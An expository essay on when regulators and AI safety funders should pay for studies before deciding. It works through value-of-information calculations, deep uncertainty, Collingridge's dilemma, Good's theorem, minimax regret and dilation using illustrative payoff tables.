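# Studying first or deciding now: staged information-gathering in AI governance and safety research funding

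## The choice between studying first and deciding now

Governments and research funders often have to act on a technology before they know what it will do. A regulator deciding whether firms may offer a new class of AI systems can permit or restrict them based on what it knows today, or it can first pay for studies, such as laboratory tests, small trials with real users, or reviews of accidents in similar technologies. A foundation that funds AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, can likewise fund a year of pilot grants before choosing among research programmes, and may learn that the programme it favoured does not work. Studies cost money and take time, and in the meantime either the systems spread or people go without their benefits.

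A *learning phase* is a period in which a decision-maker pays for studies before committing to a rule or a research programme. It is one part of a *pathway*, a sequence of policy or funding actions over time, including the points at which the decision-maker may switch actions. One example of a pathway is "restrict for a year, test, then permit if the tests find nothing". Another, which has no separate learning phase, is "permit now and restrict after the first serious accident".

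The order of these steps matters when a choice is *irreversible*, meaning that it cannot be undone later, or only with great difficulty. Permission can be irreversible, because a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues that regulatory regimes are also harder to change than most people expect, and describes how quickly a figure fixed in a statute can become outdated. California's bill SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill.

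### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must either permit or restrict a class of AI systems that will turn out to be either benign or harmful. The figures below are illustrative. Their unit is arbitrary but can be thought of as millions of dollars of net benefit to society.

| | Systems benign (probability 0.7) | Systems harmful (probability 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −300 | −20 |
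| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Decision theorists call the body of such a table a state-consequence matrix: each row is an act, each column a state of the world, and each cell the consequence of that act in that state. The orthodox rule, as Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, sets it out, is to choose the act with the highest average result, weighting each state by its probability. For permitting, that gives

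0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = 70 − 90 = −20.

A regulator that had to decide today, and cared only about the average outcome, would restrict the systems. They are benign with probability 0.7, so restricting them would probably block something useful. But the possible loss from allowing them is three times the possible gain, so allowing them yields less than 0 on average, while restricting them always yields 0.

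If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected value of permitting is 100(1 − *p*) − 300*p*, or 100 − 400*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below 0.25. More generally, for a gain *G* if the systems are benign and a loss *L* if they are harmful, permitting has a positive expected value when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

This threshold simplifies the regulator's question, because the regulator only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 0.25. Helgeson describes a planning exercise with a similar logic, a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts began with the existing reservoirs and a target of a 95% chance of meeting the whole demand for water in any given year. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the reservoirs would miss the target. Climate scientists then had to make only a coarse judgement about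 whether the future would be too dry or wet enough, rather than produce a detailed regional forecast. This approach loses detail, because "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortfalls, just as "harmful" in the regulator's table covers both slight and severe harm.

The funder's problem can be set out in the same kind of table. The rows are research programmes, and the columns are whether the idea behind each programme is sound. In both cases somebody has to draw up the table before anybody can calculate with it, and much of the disagreement about AI policy starts with drawing it up.

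### Risk and deep uncertainty

The probability of 0.3 in the calculation was an assumption. An insurer can estimate such a probability from records of thousands of similar houses, which show roughly how many burn down each year. The regulator has no comparable set of earlier cases.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for what we can measure, where the spread of outcomes in a group of instances is known from calculation or past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for what we cannot measure, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar instances. The first permission for a new kind of AI system is close to uncertainty in this sense.

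On Knight's account, the regulator could still write 0.3 in its table. He wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, there is "no difference for conduct" between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, because a person turns an opinion into so many successes in so many trials and treats it like any other probability. He added that hardly any decision stands quite alone, since errors in one tend to offset errors in another over a lifetime, except when a person's whole fortune or life is at stake. A regulator that feared a catastrophe would have reason to treat its own decision as such an exception.

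A regulator acting alone could therefore put its best guess in the table and proceed. But regulators seldom act alone, and the more recent idea of *deep uncertainty* covers disagreement as well as ignorance. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has adopted this definition, as given in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). The same definition appears in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* from RAND, the American research institute where much of this work began. Helgeson, drawing on formulations by Robert Lempert and by Warren Walker, adds doubt about which actions are available now and which will be available later.

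Each kind of disagreement can change the answer in the worked example:

- One adviser puts the probability of harm at 0.2 and another at 0.3. Permitting is worth +20 on the first estimate and −20 on the second.
- Both advisers accept 0.3, but one of them values the harm at −200 instead of −300. Permitting is then worth +10.
- A third adviser rejects the table. If people can get the same systems from abroad, restricting does not yield 0, because some of the harm arrives anyway.

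Deep uncertainty is therefore different from a large amount of ordinary uncertainty. Two parties who agree that the chance of harm is exactly one half know very little about which state they are in, but if they also agree on the rest of the table, they face only risk in Knight's sense. The difference matters to anyone funding studies because a good test might bring the first pair of advisers into agreement, but no test of the systems will settle how bad a given harm is. A study designed around the wrong columns may give precise answers to an irrelevant question.

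Lempert and colleagues contrast two ways of giving advice. In "predict-then-act" analysis, experts first agree on a forecast and then look for the policy that suits it best. Critics object that this tempts advisers to sound surer than their evidence allows and makes controversy worse. Under deep uncertainty, analysts instead look for policies that do tolerably well across many futures, and plan to adjust them. The two approaches are less opposed than they sound, since the IPCC's broad notion of risk includes well-known probabilities as a special case.

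AI policy appears to face deep uncertainty. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) starts from the observation that there is no single agreed trajectory for AI progress up to 2030. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that policy can fail in such conditions through gridlock, where the parties cannot agree on their assumptions and so do nothing, or through overconfidence, where they settle on a plan that fails once events depart from it. A learning phase might remedy overconfidence but still end in gridlock.

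### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

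Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) recounts it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The harms are now plain, but change is difficult, partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political reason, which is that once a technology is widely used, there are people and firms with an interest in keeping it as it is.

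Early guesses can also do harm by drawing attention to the wrong danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives the example of the first railways, when the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

In the worked example, the dilemma means that the values in the table change while the regulator is studying. The estimate of *p* improves, but if the systems are on the market, the value of restricting them falls below 0, because hospitals, banks and schools have come to depend on them and would have to rebuild their work. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma more acute because developers release new versions quickly, the systems are opaque and spread across sectors, and one failure can set off others.

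Collingridge would have rejected the table. He thought that better forecasting could not solve the problem, because people deciding about a young technology act in ignorance and have no probabilities to work with. He advised them to keep future options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover and cheap to correct. Croy points out that making decisions easy to correct costs money, often a lot, and that choosing how much to spend requires forecasting how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor the air for exhaust fumes.

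The objection is a good one, and it suggests a weaker and more useful form of the dilemma, in which consequences can be more or less foreseeable. Croy notes that the consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. Genus and Stirling similarly observe that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions, before anyone has experience with the technology in question.

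The record of the past few decades is also evidence against the strict form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts much pollution control as a success because even new products emit substances whose behaviour chemists already understand. It also counts civil aviation as a success because engineers and operators built precautions into the equipment and routines. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was new, where the risk depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI looks more like these harder cases, but particular uses of it may not. A regulator that already understands a type of fraud can use that knowledge when the fraudster uses a chatbot.

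### Four positions

Writers on AI policy draw different conclusions from all this, and most of their proposals come close to one of four positions.

- Regulate now: governments should act before the harms are fully understood, because waiting for the fog to lift is, as The Regulatory Review has it, rather like letting pollution run its course.
- Wait for evidence: governments should hold off because nobody yet knows enough about AI to write good rules for it, which is the view of Edesess (2026), in *We don’t know enough yet about AI to regulate it*.
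- Build capacity to regulate while waiting: governments should avoid heavy rules for the present but spend freely on the expertise, information and legal powers that they would need in order to regulate well later, as Winter and Bullock propose.
- Deploy in order to learn: governments should let people use the systems and watch the results, since many effects of a technology show themselves only once it is in use at scale.

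A regulator that waits during a learning phase can either keep a restriction in force, which gives up the chance of +100 for as long as the phase lasts, or leave the systems on the market, which risks −300. In the current debate, people who ask governments to wait usually mean the second. Licensing schemes that would keep a system off the market until its maker has proved it safe, which Winter and Bullock discuss and reject, amount to the first.

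## When a study is worth its cost

A study is valuable to a regulator only if it could change the regulator's decision. In the worked example, the regulator would restrict the systems if it decided today, for an expected value of 0, so a study can help only by leading it to permit them when they are benign. Decision analysts estimate a study's value before anyone runs it, usually starting with a hypothetical study that is never wrong.

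### Perfect information

*EVPI*, the expected value of perfect information, is the average result of choosing after learning the true state of the world, minus the average result of making the best choice now:

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Here s is a state, P(s) is its probability, a is an act, and U(a, s) is the value of that act in that state. Σ means adding up over all states, and max means taking the highest value over all acts. In the first term the regulator learns the state and then picks the best act for it, while in the second it has to pick a single act to cover all states.

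With the illustrative figures, a fully informed regulator would permit benign systems, for a payoff of +100, and restrict harmful ones, for a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The best choice without information has an expected payoff of 0, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 70.

No study of whether these systems are harmful can be worth more than 70 to this regulator, however good its methods. De Neufville therefore treats EVPI as an upper bound in *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, a lecture for engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The bound is an easy first check because the regulator can reject a study that costs more than 70 without knowing how the study works.

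The engineer Ronald Howard made the same point in 1966 by imagining a clairvoyant who reveals an unknown quantity for a fee. His paper "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, uses the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest competing bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest competing bid would add 27/96.

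For the company, knowing the competing bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing its own cost, although the bid's range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. If it knows the competing bid, it can decide whether to win the contract, whereas if it knows only its own cost, it can avoid bidding on work that would lose money but still can't tell whether it will win. Likewise, a regulator may be very unsure how many people will use a system and only slightly unsure whether it helps fraudsters, yet have more reason to study the fraud if its decision depends on that.

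### An imperfect study

Real studies make mistakes. *EVSI*, the expected value of sample information, is what one specific imperfect study is worth:

EVSI = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

The symbol r stands for a result of the study, and P(s | r) is the probability of state s given that result. The method comes from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) and has two steps. The analyst first finds the best act for each possible result ("terminal analysis"). Then, before anyone collects data, the analyst averages over the results, weighting each by its probability ("preposterior analysis").

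Suppose a study flags 80% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 20% of benign ones. If a system has a 0.3 probability of being harmful before the study, the study flags it with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 and clears it with probability 0.62. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance of harm after each result.

| Result | Probability of result | Chance of harm afterwards | Expected value of permitting | Best choice |
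|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.38 | 0.632 | −152.6 | Restrict, for 0 |
| Clear | 0.62 | 0.097 | +61.3 | Permit, for +61.3 |

The average is 0.38 × 0 + 0.62 × 61.3 = 38. The regulator would get 0 without the study, so the study's EVSI is 38, a little over half the value of perfect information. It is worth 32 less than perfect information, with 14 lost to false alarms that keep benign systems off the market and 18 to harmful systems that the study misses.

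The study also costs money and takes time. If it costs 5 and the delay shrinks all later payoffs by 10%, its net value is 0.9 × 38 − 5 = 29.2. The regulator should commission it, and should be willing to pay up to 34.2.

This sum is simple because deciding today is worth 0. For the adviser who values the harm at −200, however, permitting today is worth +10. The study raises the expected value to 44, or 34.6 after the delay and the fee, which is 24.6 more than permitting today. Delay loses more value in this case because the regulator also postpones a benefit it could have had immediately.

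The 29.2 also depends on the restriction staying in force during the study. If the regulator left the systems on the market, and a tenth of the payoffs came in that period, it would expect to lose a further 2, a tenth of the −20 that permitting is worth. That would leave 27.2, provided the regulator could still withdraw the systems afterwards.

### Studies that cannot change the choice

A study can be informative and still have no value if none of its results would change the decision. Suppose a cheaper study flags 50% of harmful systems and 40% of benign ones. A clear result lowers the chance of harm from 0.30 to 0.263, which is still above the 0.25 threshold for permitting a system. A flag raises it to 0.349. The regulator restricts the system either way, so EVSI is 0.

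Funders should therefore support studies that could change their decision. A regulator can apply this rule roughly, without a formula, by writing down what it would do after each possible result before it commissions a study. If it would do the same thing in every case, the study has no value for that decision.

In the worked example, let *h* be the share of harmful systems that a study flags and *f* the share of benign ones. A regulator that permits a system only if the study does not flag it has an expected payoff of 70(1 − *f*) − 90(1 − *h*). EVSI is that amount, or 0 if it is negative. The better study gives 56 − 18 = 38, and the cheaper one gives 42 − 45 = −3, so its EVSI is 0.

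Higher quality therefore adds value only once a study is good enough to change the decision. Raising *h* from 50% to 53% in the cheaper study would achieve nothing, since the regulator would still restrict regardless of the result. At 55% the study would be worth 1.5, and each further percentage point would add 0.9.

Two studies that are each worth nothing can also be worth something together. If the regulator ran two studies as weak as the cheaper one, with independent errors, and permitted the systems only when both came back clear, the pair would be worth 70 × 0.36 − 90 × 0.25 = 2.7. Howard found a milder version of this in his bidding problem, where learning both unknown quantities was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Independence matters a good deal, because running the same flawed test twice would mostly repeat the same errors.

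An EVSI of 0 applies only to the decision it was calculated for, and the same study may be useful for another. Raiffa and Schlaifer treat even a scientist's judgement that a theory needs no further research as a decision, so a study with no value for this year's rule may have value for next year's research budget. But anyone who proposes a study on those grounds should be able to name the other decision.

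The same reasoning applies to companies. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how they adopt AI. In the model, a pilot is worthwhile only if it costs no more than the expected gain, discounted for time, in the later decision whether to deploy. A pilot also leaves the company better able to use future AI systems, but this ability is valuable only if the company later deploys one. A polished demonstration that teaches the company nothing it can apply to future systems cannot justify much expense, even if many people tried it.

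### A funding rule for AI pilots

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses these quantities in a procedure for organisations with more ideas for AI than money to test them. The organisation first decides what a system may do during a trial, then whether the trial is worth paying for, and finally whether to expand the system's use. In the second step, it treats EVPI as the upper limit on what a trial could be worth and compares the proposed trial's EVSI with its cost.

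The main example is an assistant that handles customers' refunds, with three different degrees of authority. All the figures are synthetic.

| Trial | Cost | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends refunds to staff | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Fund |
| Assistant pays refunds after staff approve each one | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign first |
| Assistant pays refunds alone up to a limit, live trial | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Do not fund |
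| Assistant decides refunds alone, but nobody pays them (shadow run) | $15,000 | – | $0 for benefits | Fund for information about errors |

The live trial of the autonomous assistant is not worth running, because even perfect information would be worth less than the trial costs. The trial of the assistant that pays after approval has the highest EVSI of all, $335,104, but that figure assumes the organisation is free to expand. The organisation's own risk rules would forbid the proposed expansion whatever the trial found, so the trial's EVSI for that expansion is actually 0. Srivastava therefore recommends redesigning the proposal before reconsidering the trial.

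In a shadow run, the assistant makes decisions on real cases but nobody carries them out. Staff can count its mistakes, but they cannot see whether it saves time or money, because the cases still go through the ordinary process. If each result of the run is as likely when the benefits are large as when they are small, no result can change the organisation's estimate of the benefits. The run therefore cannot change the best choice on that question, and the EVSI about benefits is 0.

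Srivastava recommends paying for the run because it may still show whether the assistant is safe enough for a live trial with human approval. But he does not calculate what that information is worth, so the case for spending the $15,000 rests on his judgement and not on the funding rule. The zero is also a simplification. He lists errors and the cost of recovering from them among the outcomes that determine the autonomous assistant's value, and a count of errors would provide some evidence about those outcomes. For a regulator asking whether the systems are harmful, the same shadow run could be the most valuable study available.

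A trial can also be uninformative because it is smaller than the planned deployment. In another of Srivastava's scenarios, 1% of refund decisions are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the organisation will tolerate losses of up to $300,000 a year. At the trial volume of 300 cases a day, expected losses would be $219,000 a year without any safeguards. The trial would therefore stay within the limit on average even if the safeguards did nothing, so passing it is no evidence that they work. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, losses without safeguards would be about $1.2 million a year, and the organisation would have to stop 75% of unsafe decisions to stay within the limit. Its reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they would stop only 31% of all unsafe decisions.

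Srivastava also calculates the value of testing a safeguard with 59 planted unsafe requests. In his model, perfect information about how many such requests the safeguard stops would be worth about $1.14 million, and the test is worth about $365,000. An organisation that valued the test at the $1.14 million upper limit could pay about three times what it is worth. Srivastava's software tests confirm that the code follows his rules, but they cannot show that the rules suit a real organisation. He acknowledges that the thresholds still need field testing.

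### Good's theorem and its premises

Every study in the calculations so far has been worth 0 or more before costs. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967: free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931, and notes that Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished manuscript.

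The proof compares the value of choosing after an experiment with the value of choosing before it. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two contain the same terms and differ only in whether one takes the best act before or after adding up over the results. Taking the best act for each result separately can never give a smaller total than taking one act for all of them, because a regulator that has read the study can still do what it would have done without it. The gain is 0 if the same act is best after every result, as with the cheaper study above, or if the regulator already knew what the result would be.

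Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for observations that make a person more confident of something but not certain of it. People reading a safety evaluation are usually in this position.

Good's theorem supports studying first only when its premises hold, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Most of the premises fit AI policy poorly, so the theorem doesn't show that governments should always study first.

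Good's result assumes that information is free. Studies of AI cost money and take time, but this is the easiest failure to repair because the remaining premises are harder to quantify. According to Wheeler, Bayesian lore holds that apparent exceptions to Good's result merely conceal a cost of learning, and that once somebody states the cost, the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off. The calculation that turned 38 into 29.2 was a trade-off of this kind.

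The decision-maker must update by Bayes's rule, choose the best act afterwards, and be certain in advance of doing both. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act. A regulator might worry that a minister under pressure from industry will permit the systems even if the study flags them. In the worked example, permitting flagged systems would reduce the study's value by 58, so the free study has a negative value if the chance of this is above about 0.66. In that case, the regulator would do better to restrict the systems today, if that decision would hold.

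The inquiry must not change the situation it investigates. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. AI research can fail in the same way when testing a system changes the system or what its developers do.

A study can lose its value if others know about it and react. In Howard's bidding example, the payoff from learning a competitor's bid depends on secrecy, because a competitor who knew that its bid had leaked would have reason to bid lower. AI developers can usually tell in advance that a regulator will run a study. A developer that expects its model to fail may publish the weights before the study ends, and the regulator can then no longer restrict them.

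A related exception arises when somebody has already predicted the choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a psychological test predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by how good an outcome it indicates, take only the closed box. Skyrms shows that they would refuse a free look inside it first, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. The exception does not arise in Good's proof, which relies on Leonard Savage's older theory, where the state of the world is separate from the act.

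Finally, the decision-maker must have one precise set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's result does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. This premise matters even to someone who plans to let the evidence decide. Raiffa and Schlaifer observe that people with very different starting probabilities often make the same choice after seeing a large sample, but that whether to collect a sample, and how large it should be, always depends critically on those probabilities. They call choosing them a "vital and unavoidable responsibility of the decision maker". A regulator whose advisers put the chance of harm at 0.2 and 0.3 has no single figure to start from, and the two advisers will value the same study differently.

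## Judging a study when nobody agrees on the probabilities

Advisers who put the chance of harm at 0.2 and 0.3 are fairly close. Suppose the regulator instead hears estimates anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and has no good reason to prefer one. It can permit the systems today, restrict them today, or keep them off the market while it runs a study and then permit them only if the study doesn't flag them. The study is the better one from the last section. It flags 80% of harmful systems and 20% of benign ones, costs 5, and shrinks later payoffs by 10%. As before, the figures are illustrative.

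If *p* is the probability of harm, the three policies have these expected values:

- Permit: 100 − 400*p*
- Study first: 0.9 × [80(1 − *p*) − 60*p*] − 5 = 67 − 126*p*
- Restrict: 0

The 80 in the second line is the average gain from a benign system, because the study clears 80% of benign systems and each is worth 100. The 60 is the average loss from a harmful system, because the study misses 20% of harmful systems and each causes a loss of 300.

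Studying first beats permitting when *p* is above about 0.12, and beats restricting when *p* is below about 0.53. Advisers who believe 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 can therefore all support the study, even though they disagree about what the regulator should do without one. An adviser who believes 0.1 would rather permit the systems at once. A flag would change this adviser's mind, because it would raise their estimate of the chance of harm to 0.31, but the possibility of a flag isn't enough to justify the fee and the delay.

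### Minimax regret

The *regret* of a policy at a given probability of harm is how far its expected value falls below that of the best available policy. At *p* = 0.1, for example, permitting is worth 60 and studying first is worth 54.4, so studying first has a regret of 5.6. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Value if *p* = 0.1 | Value if *p* = 0.5 | Largest regret |
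|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +60 | −100 | 104 |
| Study first | +54.4 | +4 | 5.6 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In this problem the largest regret falls at one end of the range, so the regulator only has to check the two ends. Studying first has by far the smallest maximum regret. It is nearly as good as permitting if the optimists are right, and slightly better than restricting if the pessimists are right.

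A more cautious rule, *maximin*, picks the policy with the best worst case. Here it also favours the study, but only narrowly, since studying first is worth 4 in the worst case and restricting is worth 0. If the range is slightly wider, with a highest estimate of 0.6 instead of 0.5, studying first is worth −8.6 in the worst case and a maximin regulator restricts. A regulator using minimax regret still studies first, because restricting would forgo 60 if the lowest estimate were right.

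Minimax regret also depends on the range of estimates. If they run from 0.05 to 0.15, the maximum regret is 8.1 for permitting and 19.3 for studying first, so the regulator should permit. If they run from 0.2 to 0.9, restricting has the smallest maximum regret, at 41.8 compared with 46.4 for studying first. The rule uses only the ends of the range, so one adviser with an extreme estimate can have more influence than ten who agree, and interested parties have a reason to supply extreme estimates.

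A regulator can guard against this by reporting how far the lowest and highest estimates would have to move to change the choice. With the lowest estimate at 0.1, minimax regret favors the study whatever the highest estimate is, though at *p* = 1 the margin is only 59 against 60. The advisers should therefore spend their time debating the lowest estimate.

### One study with many values

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse when the evidence supports a set of probabilities. The first is how the ordinary value of a study varies across the set. The second is how much the study is worth to someone who acts on the whole set using a particular rule, such as maximin.

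In the worked example, the ordinary value is the gain from studying first compared with the better of permitting and restricting today. It is −5.6 at *p* = 0.1 and +4 at *p* = 0.5, so advisers at the two ends would think the study hardly worth discussing. But it is 35.5 at *p* = 0.25, because someone who believes 0.25 doesn't know whether to permit or restrict. Iskandar proves that the highest value can lie inside the set of probabilities, so checking only the extremes can miss it. In his applied example, the value of perfect information is at most £349 at the extremes, while the true maximum is £514.

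The range from −5.6 to 35.5 includes zero, so Iskandar would call the case for the study "assumption-dependent". The regulator can't decide what to do from that label alone. A regulator using maximin would still value the study at 4, because it raises the guaranteed result from 0 to 4.

The value of information under a decision rule can fall outside the range possible with any definite probability. In Iskandar's example, one act earns +1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other act does the reverse. For anyone with a definite probability, perfect information is worth between 0 and 1. For a maximin decision-maker who knows nothing about the probabilities, it is worth 2, because the guaranteed result rises from −1 to +1. The value falls to 1 if that person may choose between the acts by tossing a coin. Iskandar therefore asks analysts to fix the rule before they see any results.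 Otherwise, a regulator that wanted a study could look for a rule that justified it.

### Dilation

The advisers have so far disputed *p* but accepted the study's error rates. If they dispute the error rates as well, even a free study can make the regulator worse off, which Good's theorem rules out for anyone with precise probabilities. The reason is *dilation*, in which new evidence widens the range of probabilities a person considers possible, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993.

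Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a very simple case, in which someone knows exactly how likely an event is and then observes something whose connection with the event is completely unknown. To apply it to the regulator, suppose every adviser agrees that the chance of harm is 0.2, so permitting is worth +20. The regulator then receives a free study, but nobody knows what share *h* of harmful systems it flags, or what share *f* of benign ones. After a flag, the chance of harm is

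0.2*h* / (0.2*h* + 0.8*f*).

The probability that a flagged system is harmful is 1 if the study flags only harmful systems, 0 if it flags only benign ones, and may be anything in between. The probability that a cleared system is harmful has the same range. The regulator started with a probability of harm of exactly 0.2, and after either result that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Without the study, a maximin regulator would have permitted the systems. After either result, permitting has a worst case of −300, so the regulator restricts them and gets 0. Because it can foresee this, it would give up as much as 20 to avoid seeing the free study. Grünwald and Halpern class this as time inconsistency, because the decision-maker will not want to carry out the plan that looks best beforehand.

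Complete ignorance about a test is rare, but a milder dispute can have the same effect. Suppose the advisers agree only that *h* is between 0.4 and 0.8 and *f* is between 0.2 and 0.6. The chance of harm is then between 0.14 and 0.5 after a flag, and between 0.06 and 0.27 after a clear result. Both ranges extend above the threshold of 0.25, so the maximin regulator restricts whichever result the test gives.

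Those ranges allow for a study that flags benign systems more often than harmful ones. If everyone agreed that *h* was at least as large as *f*, a clear result could not raise the chance of harm above 0.2, and the regulator would permit the systems after such a result. The regulator can therefore gain a good deal by checking beforehand that the study will flag harmful systems at least as often as benign ones.

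One response to dilation is to ignore the evidence. Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. The address may well be relevant, but the doctor does not know how, and many doctors would disregard it. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the evidence is the best policy by the maximin standard when no connection between evidence and outcome can be ruled out. They concede that the standard is open to dispute and that Seidenfeld rejects it.

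The case for ignoring evidence weakens as people learn how the evidence relates to the outcome. Grünwald and Halpern consider someone who updates a conventional "uninformative" prior by Bayes's rule. With a small sample, this person can do worse than someone who ignores the evidence, but with a larger one they do almost as well in the worst case and much better in most others. A regulator with years of results from a test, and records of what the tested systems later did, is in a much better position than one trying a new test.

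The regulator can also commit to a plan in advance. Iskandar's method judges a whole plan, including the response to each result, before the study begins. Because one possible plan is to ignore the result, a free study can't have a negative value to a maximin regulator that will keep to its plan. In the example with a completely unknown test, the best plan is to permit the systems whatever the study finds, and the study is worth 0 instead of −20. Keeping to that plan is politically difficult, because few ministers would want to permit a system that an official study had just flagged.

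Other replies change the theory of belief. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds probabilities about which probabilities are right, and argues that dilation then effectively disappears at the highest level, though part of the argument rests on a conjecture. This would not help advisers who cannot agree on the added probabilities either. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) notes that anyone using imprecise probabilities must choose an updating rule, and that the choice carries an assumption about how information came to be missing. Some rules can also produce the opposite of dilation, *contraction*, in which a range of probabilities narrows whatever the evidence is.

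Bradley and Steele accept that people with imprecise beliefs may sometimes decline free evidence, but they prefer decision theories that permit this to theories that require it. That seems the right attitude for a regulator. Dilation is a reason for a regulator to validate a test and publish how it plans to respond to the results, but hardly ever a reason to decline the evidence.

### Break-even analysis

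The calculations above all start from a range of probabilities. *Break-even analysis* instead starts from the decision and finds the value an uncertain quantity would need for a policy to be worthwhile. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider using it for AI rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain, and possible harms too large, for standard cost-benefit analysis.

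In the worked example, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.53 are break-even probabilities. Advisers who estimate the probability at 0.3 and 0.5 can see that their disagreement doesn't affect the choice, because both estimates lie between 0.25 and 0.53.

The same method works for quantities other than *p*. Suppose half of the harm would reach the public from abroad even if the regulator restricted the systems. Restricting harmful systems would then yield −150 instead of 0, and the probability at which restricting becomes better than permitting would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. The regulator can also calculate what share of harmful systems a study must catch to beat an immediate restriction. With the same false-alarm rate, the study must catch 44% if *p* is 0.3 and 77% if *p* is 0.5. A regulator could require 77% in the study's contract without settling who is right about *p*.

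Break-even analysis is much less helpful for catastrophes. If permitting could cause a loss of 1 million, in the example's units, against a possible gain of 100, the break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000. No available evidence could show whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is above or below that, and someone could use the same calculation against almost any technology by imagining a large enough loss. Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution where harm could be near-existential. They also call for better qualitative reasoning and for keeping the freedom to revise rules. The case for keeping that freedom rests on real options.

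### Robust decision making

Minimax regret compares policies that somebody has already written down. *Robust decision making*, a method developed largely by researchers at RAND, uses the failures of those policies to design better ones. A policy is robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. The analysis has four steps:

1. The parties agree on the candidate policies, the uncertain quantities, what counts as success, and a model that connects them. They do not have to agree on probabilities.
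2. Analysts run every policy through many combinations of the uncertain quantities.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the runs in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The parties revise the policies in light of those conditions, and the analysts run the model again.

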